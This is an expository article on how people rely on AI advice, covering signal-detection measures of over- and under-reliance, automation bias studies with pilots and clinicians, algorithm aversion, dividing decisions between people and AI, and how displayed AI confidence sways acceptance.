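The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The reviewer accepts 76 of 80 right answers and 16 of 20 wrong ones, so *H* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.80. This makes *z*(*H*) 1.64, *z*(*F*) 0.84, *d′* 0.80 and *c* −1.24. A *d′* of zero would mean she accepts right and wrong answers equally often. *c* is negative when she leans towards accepting answers and positive when she leans towards overriding them. A *d′* of 0.80 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 for her own judgment of the advice, where 0.5 is chance.

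The hotel-review averages give a *d′* of about 0.04, so those participants could hardly tell right advice from wrong. This is unsurprising, since they classified only 55.5% of the reviews correctly on their own.

Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.43, meaning that people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a *c* of about 0.63, meaning that they were very reluctant to take advice. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements. People got 17 or 18 of the 34 right, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. In these datasets, under-reliance caused more errors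 than over-reliance.

Values of *d′* are comparable only if researchers calculate them from the same kinds of cases. The reviewer in the example has a *d′* of 0.80 over all 100 cases, but only 0.24 over the 28 in which she initially disagreed with the AI. The first figure reflects how well her rulings filter out the AI's errors, including those she catches because she knows the right answer. The second reflects how well she chooses between her view and the AI's when they conflict.

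### A warning compared with useful training

Suppose a warning that the AI makes mistakes now makes the reviewer more cautious. Or suppose training teaches her to recognise some of its mistakes. Either way, the AI is still right in 80 cases out of 100.

| | At first | After a warning | After useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 60 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 9 | 8 |
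| Over-reliance | 80% | 45% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.69 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −1.24 | −0.27 | −0.59 |
| Correct rulings | 80 | 71 | 86 |

The warning reduces over-reliance almost as much as the training does, but it doesn't make her any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She rejects 7 more wrong answers but also 16 more right ones, so her correct rulings fall from 80 to 71. No other criterion would have helped much. With a *d′* of 0.80 and an AI that is right 80% of the time, her maximum is between 80 and 81 correct rulings, barely more than she would get by accepting every answer.

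The warning may still be worthwhile if over-reliance does more harm than under-reliance. It breaks even when accepting a wrong answer is 16/7, or about 2.3, times as bad as rejecting a right one. At the benefits agency's ratio of nine to one, the reviewer's errors do 148 units of harm at first, 101 after the warning and 78 after the training. Overriding all 100 answers would do 80, barely more than her errors do after training, so she is still too willing to accept. If she kept roughly her new sensitivity but accepted only 51 right answers and 2 wrong ones, the harm would fall to 47.

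The best criterion depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and how bad each kind of mistake is (*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, 2018). A remedy for over-reliance must therefore either raise sensitivity or move the criterion closer to its best value. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets would move closer to that value by accepting more advice.

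A score that combines accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice can hide which of the two has changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a measure of "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than not, people can raise such a score just by accepting more of its advice.

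### Trust and reliance

Asking people how much they trust an AI is easier than recording two judgments for every case, but it measures an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option.

Even when a questionnaire asks directly about reliance, the answers predict behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. In Johnson's experiment, both groups had the same median trust rating, 3.38, although one accepted more wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that a high rating doesn't necessarily indicate over-reliance, because people may express trust in a system that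 merely agrees with them. An agency therefore can't learn from a survey whether its caseworkers catch the system's mistakes.

### How experiments differ from practice

Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated AI, with answers that the researchers had made up or selected. This lets researchers control when the errors occur, but the errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, raises this concern about a well-known experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The results show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, and do not apply directly to a working product. Rosbach and colleagues used a real model, which made large errors on about half the images because many came from datasets it had not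 been trained on. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, who may have had little knowledge to check the advice against.

Experimenters often show participants more AI errors than they would see in practice. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected the reviews so that half its advice was wrong. The higher error rate is useful because a system that is right 95% of the time would make only about 2 errors in 40 cases, too few to measure over-reliance. Even with the 20 errors in the 100-case example, a single reviewer's *d′* has a standard error of about 0.4, so the rise from 0.80 to 1.69 after training could still be due to chance.

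But a high error rate makes suspicion look more useful than it is. Suppose the reviewer accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, but the AI is right in only 50 cases out of 100. The warning then raises her correct rulings from 57.5 to 65. If the AI is right in 95 cases, the same warning lowers them from about 91 to 74. It improves her accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. (In practice the shares would probably change as well, since people who keep encountering errors may become warier without any warning.)

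## Automation bias and how it differs from reasonable reliance

A reviewer may accept an AI's wrong answer after checking the evidence and finding nothing against it, or may not check the evidence because the AI has already answered. An over-reliance rate includes both cases, but only the second shows automation bias. Researchers first studied this bias in aviation, where automation prevented many human errors but also seemed to introduce new ones.

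### The cockpit experiments

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated engine fire, using an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of the pilots did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

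In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. They defined automation bias as the errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and distinguished two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the caseworker stops a claimant's payments on a recommendation that the bank records contradict. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she overlooks an obvious problem in the records. If the system displays a confidence score only when it flags something, she has no score showing how likely it is that an unflagged case is free of problems.

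When the pilots in that study described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. So a reviewer's report that she checked is weak evidence that she did.

Someone who misses a problem that the system failed to flag might have missed it without the system too. To test this, *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared 80 students who flew simulated missions with or without an automated aid. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and they pressed a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid announced the events and told the students what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

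| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The students without the aid received no instructions, right or wrong. The 6.0 is what remains of their total after subtracting the other two rows.)

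The students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for those without it, so the aid caused most of these omissions. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because the aid led them to give about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events it got wrong.

The students didn't think the aid was infallible either. On average, they estimated that it was about 82% reliable, both at announcing events and at giving the right instruction, when it was actually 94% reliable at each. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka added a co-pilot to help watch the display, but this reduced neither kind of error.

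### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Complacency usually means monitoring an automated system too little, and researchers disagree about whether it differs from automation bias. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) note that some researchers emphasise different causes, while others emphasise a shared basis in attention and decision-making. The review uses the two terms interchangeably.

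Jovchevski and colleagues usefully distinguish weak from strong automation bias. A caseworker who accepts the AI's wrong answer without opening the bank records shows weak bias, which they consider close to complacency and plausibly a form of negligence. A caseworker who reads the records, sees that they contradict the AI, and follows it anyway shows strong bias, treating the system as a higher authority than the evidence. Only the first caseworker has monitored too little. Showing the records beside the recommendation might therefore help the first, but is less likely to help the second, who has already read them.

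Skitka tested which of these explains commission errors. In three questionnaire studies with 200 students in total, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about a failing aircraft engine, an overheating car or an overheating nuclear reactor. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average choices were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, so they had no overall preference for the computer when they could see both sources. This suggests that the students in the flight simulator showed weak bias, following wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges.

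However, the averages hide large differences between people. In the aircraft study, most students leaned somewhat towards one source or the other, and in the reactor study they were spread evenly over the whole scale. The students also had exact reliability figures, which reviewers seldom have. A caseworker who overestimates the AI's reliability could read contrary evidence and still discount it. Some commission errors may also have little to do with automation. In the reactor study, the students favoured whichever source recommended a shutdown, computer or gauges, so they may have preferred acting to doing nothing.

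Possible cases of strong automation bias come from outside the laboratory. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system's threat classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. But even this is not a clear case of automation bias, because operators can know that a system is unreliable without having evidence that a particular aircraft is friendly.

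### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, in which radiologists read scans with suggestions from a supposed AI. Jovchevski and colleagues report that wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the wrong suggestions.

In the 1998 cockpit study, by contrast, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This may be because expertise helps people recognise a wrong suggestion about an image they are examining, but can't help them with an instrument they aren't watching. Omission errors occur in medicine too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

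The mammography experiment shows that a suggestion can sway even experts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats simulated reading experiments as sources of hypotheses rather than proof of an effect.

There is less evidence about wrong advice from language models. The same review describes a trial in which such advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so the training doesn't fully protect them. But without a comparison with untrained physicians, we can't tell whether it helped.

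An AI can improve people's accuracy overall even when automation bias causes some of their mistakes. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in MRI scans of knees. With an AI's help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, affecting less than 2% of readings, to automation bias. If using the AI means accepting those mistakes, a reviewer might still reasonably decide to use it.

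### The case for not checking

Following an AI unchecked can be rational, the argument goes, because checking takes time and attention and the AI is usually right. If the expected harm from its occasional errors is too small to justify the effort of finding them, the reviewer should accept its answers without checking, and the errors that get through don't show that she was biased.

To make this exact, let *p* again be the probability that the AI is right, *a* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *o* the cost of overriding a right one. Suppose that a check costs *k*, exposes a share *d* of wrong answers and leads the reviewer to override a share *f* of right ones. Checking is then worthwhile when

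$$(1-p)\,d\,a > k + p\,f\,o$$

Suppose the caseworker's checks expose 60% of wrong recommendations and make her override 2% of right ones. The agency treats wrongly stopping a claimant's payments as nine times as harmful as wrongly continuing them, which counts as one unit of harm. If a recommendation to stop payments has a 95% chance of being right, checking it prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 9 = 0.27 units of harm and causes about 0.02. The check is worth her five minutes if she would prevent less than 0.25 units of harm by spending them elsewhere. If the AI is right 99.5% of the time, the net benefit falls to less than 0.01 units, and she should probably spend the time on another file.

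The first premise is often but not always true. In Skitka's flight experiment, the gauges were on the same screen as the aid's instructions. If ignoring the gauges had freed the students' attention for other work, the students with the aid should have kept the marker on the target better. Skitka found no significant difference, and the two groups reported equal effort. The students with the aid were less accurate on the faulty events without being measurably better at tracking.

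A defender of the argument could reply that the students had little at stake, so even a glance at a gauge may not have been worth the effort. But this reply shows a weakness in the argument, because the reviewer does the work of checking while the claimant, patient or defendant suffers most of the harm from a wrong ruling. Skipping the check can therefore be rational for the reviewer and still be wrong by the agency's standard, which counts both the effort of checking and the harm from wrong rulings.

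The second premise has some support in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found that 121 of 140 studies reported positive results for people working with AI, although the outcomes ranged from accuracy to user acceptance and can't be pooled. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a large Swedish screening trial in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the workload of reading scans by 44%, so less human checking was compatible with better results. It also describes a sepsis model, already in use in hospitals, that had an AUROC of only 0.63 when researchers tested it independently. A reviewer therefore can't infer from the accuracy of other systems that her own is usually right.

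A low error rate alone doesn't justify accepting an AI's answers unchecked, because expected harm is the likelihood of an error multiplied by its severity. Suppose an AI is right 99.9% of the time, but accepting one of its wrong answers does 1,000 units of harm. The same kind of check would then prevent an average of 0.6 units of harm per case, more than twice as much as it did at 95% accuracy.

The reviewer's own experience is also a poor guide to errors this rare. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, there is a 74% chance that 300 answers in a row will all be right. Even if one in 100 is wrong, the chance is about 5%. And a reviewer who doesn't check may not learn of an error when it occurs. Romeo and Conti point out that higher accuracy can make automation bias more likely, because people stop critically evaluating a system that seems highly reliable.

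In Skitka's flight study, students with the aid gave 11.2 more correct responses on ordinary events than students without it, but 6.2 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid therefore did more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary one. The difference in harm between shutting down the only working engine and missing a routine radio call certainly exceeds that ratio.

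Unchecked acceptance is most defensible when the AI has a good record on similar cases, the worst plausible error is tolerable, and no visible evidence contradicts the answer. Jovchevski and colleagues include the last condition in their concept of automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if no contrary evidence is available. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Their example is the reported use of an AI targeting system by Israeli forces in Gaza, in which analysts sometimes spent only seconds on each target. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no realistic chance to verify the targets, the resulting killings are due to wrongful use of the system, not to automation bias.

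### When people trust the AI too little

People can also err by relying on automation too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance, from disuse, meaning the neglect of automation that would have helped. More recent work on disuse often concerns algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may discount its advice, even if it demonstrably outperforms human judgment.

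Physicians can fail to benefit from a language model that does better than they do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The scores don't show whether the physicians distrusted the model, asked it the wrong questions or rarely consulted it.

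*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) examined the causes of such under-reliance more closely. In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true, calibrated by the researchers, and could search the web before answering. They earned more for accurate answers.

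Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. But when the AI gave a statement a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than chance. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

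People could override a confident AI too often because they trust it too little or because they trust themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimated both effects with the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + c\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here *x* is the AI's probability, *s* is the probability that the person's own information supports, and *p* is the person's final probability. If the two sources are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, an ideal reasoner has *b* = *c* = 1, which means multiplying the odds, as in the earlier example. Participants had *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.6, so they gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own information far too much.

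In that earlier example, the AI gave its answer a 90% probability and the reviewer's evidence favored the opposite answer at 70%, so the AI's answer was about 79% likely to be right. Someone with the participants' weights would put it at about 60%. Professional radiologists in an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues had a *b* of 0.26 and a *c* of 0.87. Someone with those weights would put it at about 46% and reject the AI's answer. Unlike the online participants, the radiologists weighted their own information about correctly but neglected the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice, though two studies on different tasks can't establish this.

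Other results point to overconfidence among the online participants. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people combine evidence, and Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this analysis in advance. But they show that a person who ignores an AI's advice is not necessarily showing algorithm aversion. She may take the AI's number nearly at face value and still override it because she is too sure of her own estimate.

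### How both patterns can hold

The same participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. On average, seeing the AI's probabilities reduced their time spent, use of outside sources and clicks on a search link by 9% to 11%.

A reviewer can reasonably check less when a calibrated AI is confident, because there are likely to be fewer errors to find. But checking less also weakens the reviewer's own evidence. A person can rely on the AI too much when gathering evidence and too little when weighing it. For example, the caseworker may skim the bank records because the screen shows "95%", notice one odd deposit, and give her hasty reading of it too much weight. She may then miss the entry that would have exposed an AI error, or override a correct AI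 decision because of the deposit.

In the fact-checking experiment, the loss from reduced effort was small. When the AI rated a statement less than 25% likely to be true, participants' own information was 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer than when they worked without the AI. Across all statements, the estimated loss was 0.1 percentage points. The loss may differ in other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%.

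Over-reliance and under-reliance can also appear in the same set of rulings. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right. A reviewer accepts 75 of the 90 right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. A researcher who looks only at the AI's errors will see that she accepted 70% of them, which is strong evidence of over-reliance. But in a yes/no task she makes 78 correct rulings, and she would have made 90 by accepting every answer. A researcher who compares her accuracy with the AI's will conclude that she follows it too little. Both researchers are right, because she is bad at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

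The type of task probably also matters. Someone who hasn't looked at a gauge has no opinion about it to be overconfident in, so they don't resist an instruction from the aid. A fact-checker who has searched the web has formed a view and may defend it. This would explain why monitoring experiments tend to find automation bias, while many experiments in which people first form an opinion find under-reliance, as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed.

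### Dividing cases between people and the AI

If people do worse when the AI is confident than when it is unsure, one solution is to let each decide the cases they handle better. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with new participants in the second stage of their experiment. Under the best policy, the AI decided every statement to which it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest after seeing the AI's probability.

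| Who decides | Share right |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with letting people decide everything with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added almost nothing, presumably because the AI was uncertain about those cases and its probability gave them little useful information. But if people must make every decision, they should see the probability, since it raised their accuracy by 3.4 points.

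The caseworker's agency couldn't copy these cut-offs unchanged. They weight both kinds of mistake equally, and they come from lay people checking statements, not from specialists with access to evidence the AI lacks. The policy also gives the AI the final say in the cases where it is most confident, which the law or the agency's own rules may forbid.

When AI is more accurate, people can improve less on its decisions. Agarwal and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with web search on the same kind of statements, and it was right 86.4% of the time. Assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, they estimated that the best policy would still leave 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

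## Why high confidence persuades even when the answer is wrong

People often take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy or competence. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) named this habit the confidence heuristic. In its three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed to the students.

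The preference may arise partly because people judge forecasts one at a time. Suppose two advisers both predict the right direction for 70% of stocks, but one always claims to be 70% sure and the other 90% sure. The more confident forecast looks better whenever it is right, which is 70% of the time. But the more confident adviser has the worse Brier score, 0.25 compared with 0.21, because the score penalizes a wrong forecast much more heavily at 90% than at 70%. A client would have to track both advisers' results over many stocks to notice.

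Relying on confidence is often sensible. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) note that people's confidence and accuracy often go together, although the link can be weak. They contrast the confidence heuristic with the more careful habit of presuming that advisers are calibrated until evidence shows otherwise. In earlier experiments by Tenney and colleagues with invented eyewitness testimony, an error damaged a confident witness's credibility much more than an unsure witness's.

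### When errors come to light

Sah and colleagues asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen full-body photographs then gave an estimate with a confidence percentage, and participants could revise their own estimates. Confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

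With this feedback, confidence raised the credibility ratings of accurate advisers and lowered those of inaccurate ones. Accurate advisers received an average rating of 4.00 when they were confident and 3.67 when they were unconfident. Inaccurate advisers received 2.23 when confident and 2.84 when unconfident.

A second experiment with 377 people varied the feedback. After each photograph, some participants learned how accurate the adviser had been, some learned nothing, and some could buy the information with one of the lottery tickets they were earning. The table shows the average weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

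| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

When feedback was free, people moved further towards accurate advisers (82%) than inaccurate ones (53%), and the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was not statistically significant. Without feedback, people moved about equally far towards accurate advisers (77%) and inaccurate ones (79%), and confidence made a large difference.

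Participants who had to pay for feedback bought it only about 22% of the time. With a confident adviser, 35% bought it at least once, compared with 53% with an unconfident one. Those who bought none moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% of the way towards unconfident ones, while those who bought some moved equally far towards both. The buyers may have been more careful people to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the feedback caused the difference.

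The participants without feedback were reasoning sensibly. If an adviser has better photographs and is 95% sure, it makes sense to move most of the way towards the advice, provided the 95% is calibrated. The participants had no way to check that it was. Buying less feedback on a confident adviser is reasonable under the same assumption, but it leaves people with fewer checks on the advice that would sway them most if it were wrong.

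### What an AI score lacks

A colleague who tells the caseworker he is certain, and turns out to be wrong, loses some of her trust, so he has a reason to say it only when he is certain. This incentive is imperfect even among people because, as Sah and colleagues point out, many professional advisers earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is right. An AI system has no personal stake in the score it displays. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but one wrong "95%" in a benefits office is unlikely to hurt that reputation.

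The caseworker also seldom finds out whether a recommendation was right, so she may keep trusting the score however often it is wrong. Even if she did find out, she would learn slowly. The bad advisers in the weight experiments were easy to spot because they were wrong five times in a row. But if a system displays 95% and is right only 85% of the time, there is an 18% chance that it makes no more than one error in 20 cases, and one error is what she would expect if the score were calibrated. If the agency then updates the system, what she learned about the old score may no longer apply.

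People can also ask a colleague why he is certain. They can ask a language model the same question, but its explanation, like its stated confidence, is only generated text.

An AI can lose credibility quickly when its error is obvious. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which people had AI teammates. One AI interrupted a question about a "large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat" to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game. The caseworker is unlikely to recognise her system's mistakes so easily.

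### Confidence labels on right and wrong answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how AI confidence labels affect people's decisions. Their 184 participants worked on 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The "AI" was a script that answered 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly, which still made it a useful adviser because people in a pilot study had solved only about 26%.

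The researchers grouped the puzzles by how well the AI's confidence label matched whether its answer was right. Eight were "calibrated", meaning the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Seven were "miscalibrated", meaning it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

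Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated scores improve decisions, but their classification makes this hard to establish.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | "Calibrated" | "Miscalibrated" |
| **Low confidence** | "Miscalibrated" | "Calibrated" |

People gave up right answers more readily when the wrong advice was labeled high confidence. The paper's measure of automation bias was 0.46 for wrong advice with a high confidence label and 0.14 for wrong advice with a low one. The paper presents the effect of miscalibration as a separate finding, but it is the same one. When the advice is wrong, the "miscalibrated" cases are the high confidence cases and the "calibrated" cases are the low confidence cases, so the figures are identical.

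Calibration is also a property of a group of answers, so a single answer can't be miscalibrated. If "high" is supposed to mean 90%, and 90% of the answers marked "high" are right, this classification would still count the other 10% as miscalibrated. Everyone in the experiment also used the same AI, and it wasn't well calibrated. Its high and low labels matched the correctness of its answers in only 8 of 15 cases. The 20-point gain comes from cases where the label pointed to the right decision, and the 2-point gain from cases where it pointed to the wrong one, so an agency that recalibrated its scores could not expect a 20-point improvement.

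The experiment shows that labels influence people in both directions. Each figure in the next table is the odds of a harmful response divided by the odds of the helpful one, so a figure above 1 means the harmful response was more common.

| Label | Wrong advice: giving up a right answer | Right advice: keeping a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

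(For right advice, the paper gives slightly different figures when it classifies the same cases by calibration: 0.54 instead of 0.53, and 6.29 instead of 5.96.)

People who started with the right answer kept it more often than not, even when wrong advice was labeled high-confidence. But when correct advice was labeled low-confidence, people who started with a wrong answer usually kept that too. If participants solved about as few puzzles alone as the people in the pilot, they also started with many more wrong answers than right ones. Under-reliance on low-confidence advice was therefore at least as serious a problem here as over-reliance on high-confidence advice.

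The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because each puzzle appeared with only one label and some puzzles may have been harder than others. Differences in difficulty may explain why wrong advice did less harm with a medium label than with a low one, though that could also be due to chance.

Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful in calibrated cases, at 2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed when confidence and accuracy did not match. But people would also give similar ratings if they recognised some of the right answers. The confidence label mattered more, with average ratings of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

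### Whether people notice

The city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues is a better test of miscalibration, because each group used an AI with the same accuracy but a different average confidence. Participants also said whether they thought the AI's confidence was appropriate. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and about the same share of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most people in both groups thought the AI's confidence was appropriate.

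The overconfident AI's displayed confidence led participants to adopt its advice much more often than the calibrated AI's, but they didn't report trusting it noticeably more. Their average trust in its overall capability was 5.22, compared with 5.19 for the calibrated AI.

These participants had practised with the AI but were not told which of its answers were right. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues gave another 126 people feedback and told them whether the AI was over- or underconfident. About three quarters then recognised the problem, but their final results did not improve significantly because they also rejected more of the AI's correct advice.

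Exaggerated confidence can help. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This is possible if people otherwise give the AI too little weight, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. Someone who underweights the AI as much as those participants did would respond to a displayed 94% as they should respond to 90%. But the exaggeration would mislead a reviewer who takes the number at face value, and it makes the AI's wrong answers more persuasive as well as its right ones.

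### Confidence without a number

An answer can seem confident even without a score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not improve its accuracy. According to Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, the 301 participants also became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations thus seem to lower the acceptance criterion without changing sensitivity.

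Koch suggests that people take an elaborate, fluent explanation as a sign of expertise, and may mistake having read it for having understood the problem. Or they may expect a longer explanation to contain more evidence, which would be reasonable if they then checked that evidence. If the AI lists the three deposits it flagged as undeclared income, the caseworker can look them up, but three paragraphs on the importance of accurate income reporting give her nothing to check.

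Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations in the trivia tournament and tested how well each one predicted whether the answer was right and whether the team would choose it. Whether an explanation contained quotations predicted the teams' choices with 70% accuracy. The best predictors of a right answer were how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76%) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%), both as judged by a language model. Only one feature, whether the explanation was grounded in evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding quotations to an explanation would change anyone's mind.

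People can also take speed as a sign of confidence. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched a person and a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The observers rated how confident each choice seemed, from 0 to 100. Faster choices seemed more confident, as did correct ones. The robot also seemed more confident than the person (54 compared with 46 on average), although the same procedure had generated the behaviour of both.

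The difference between AI and people also appeared when the researchers called the robot a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general knowledge quiz, but it was not significant when the task was to categorise emotions. In another experiment, people first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. Both were then right 65% of the time, but people still thought the first seemed more confident. Some of the confidence people see in an AI therefore comes from what they already believe about its ability.

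People can judge an AI to be confident and still think its answer is wrong. But Colombatto and Fleming also tested whether people would take advice, and found that they took it more often from an algorithm than from a person.

People who reply quickly are often confident. A chatbot's response time can depend on how busy its servers are or how much text it has to write, so it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. People may also interpret the delay inconsistently. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes research in which brief delays made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* reports that people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the AI more favourably than those who waited 2 seconds, even when the content was identical, but the wait did not change how they used it.

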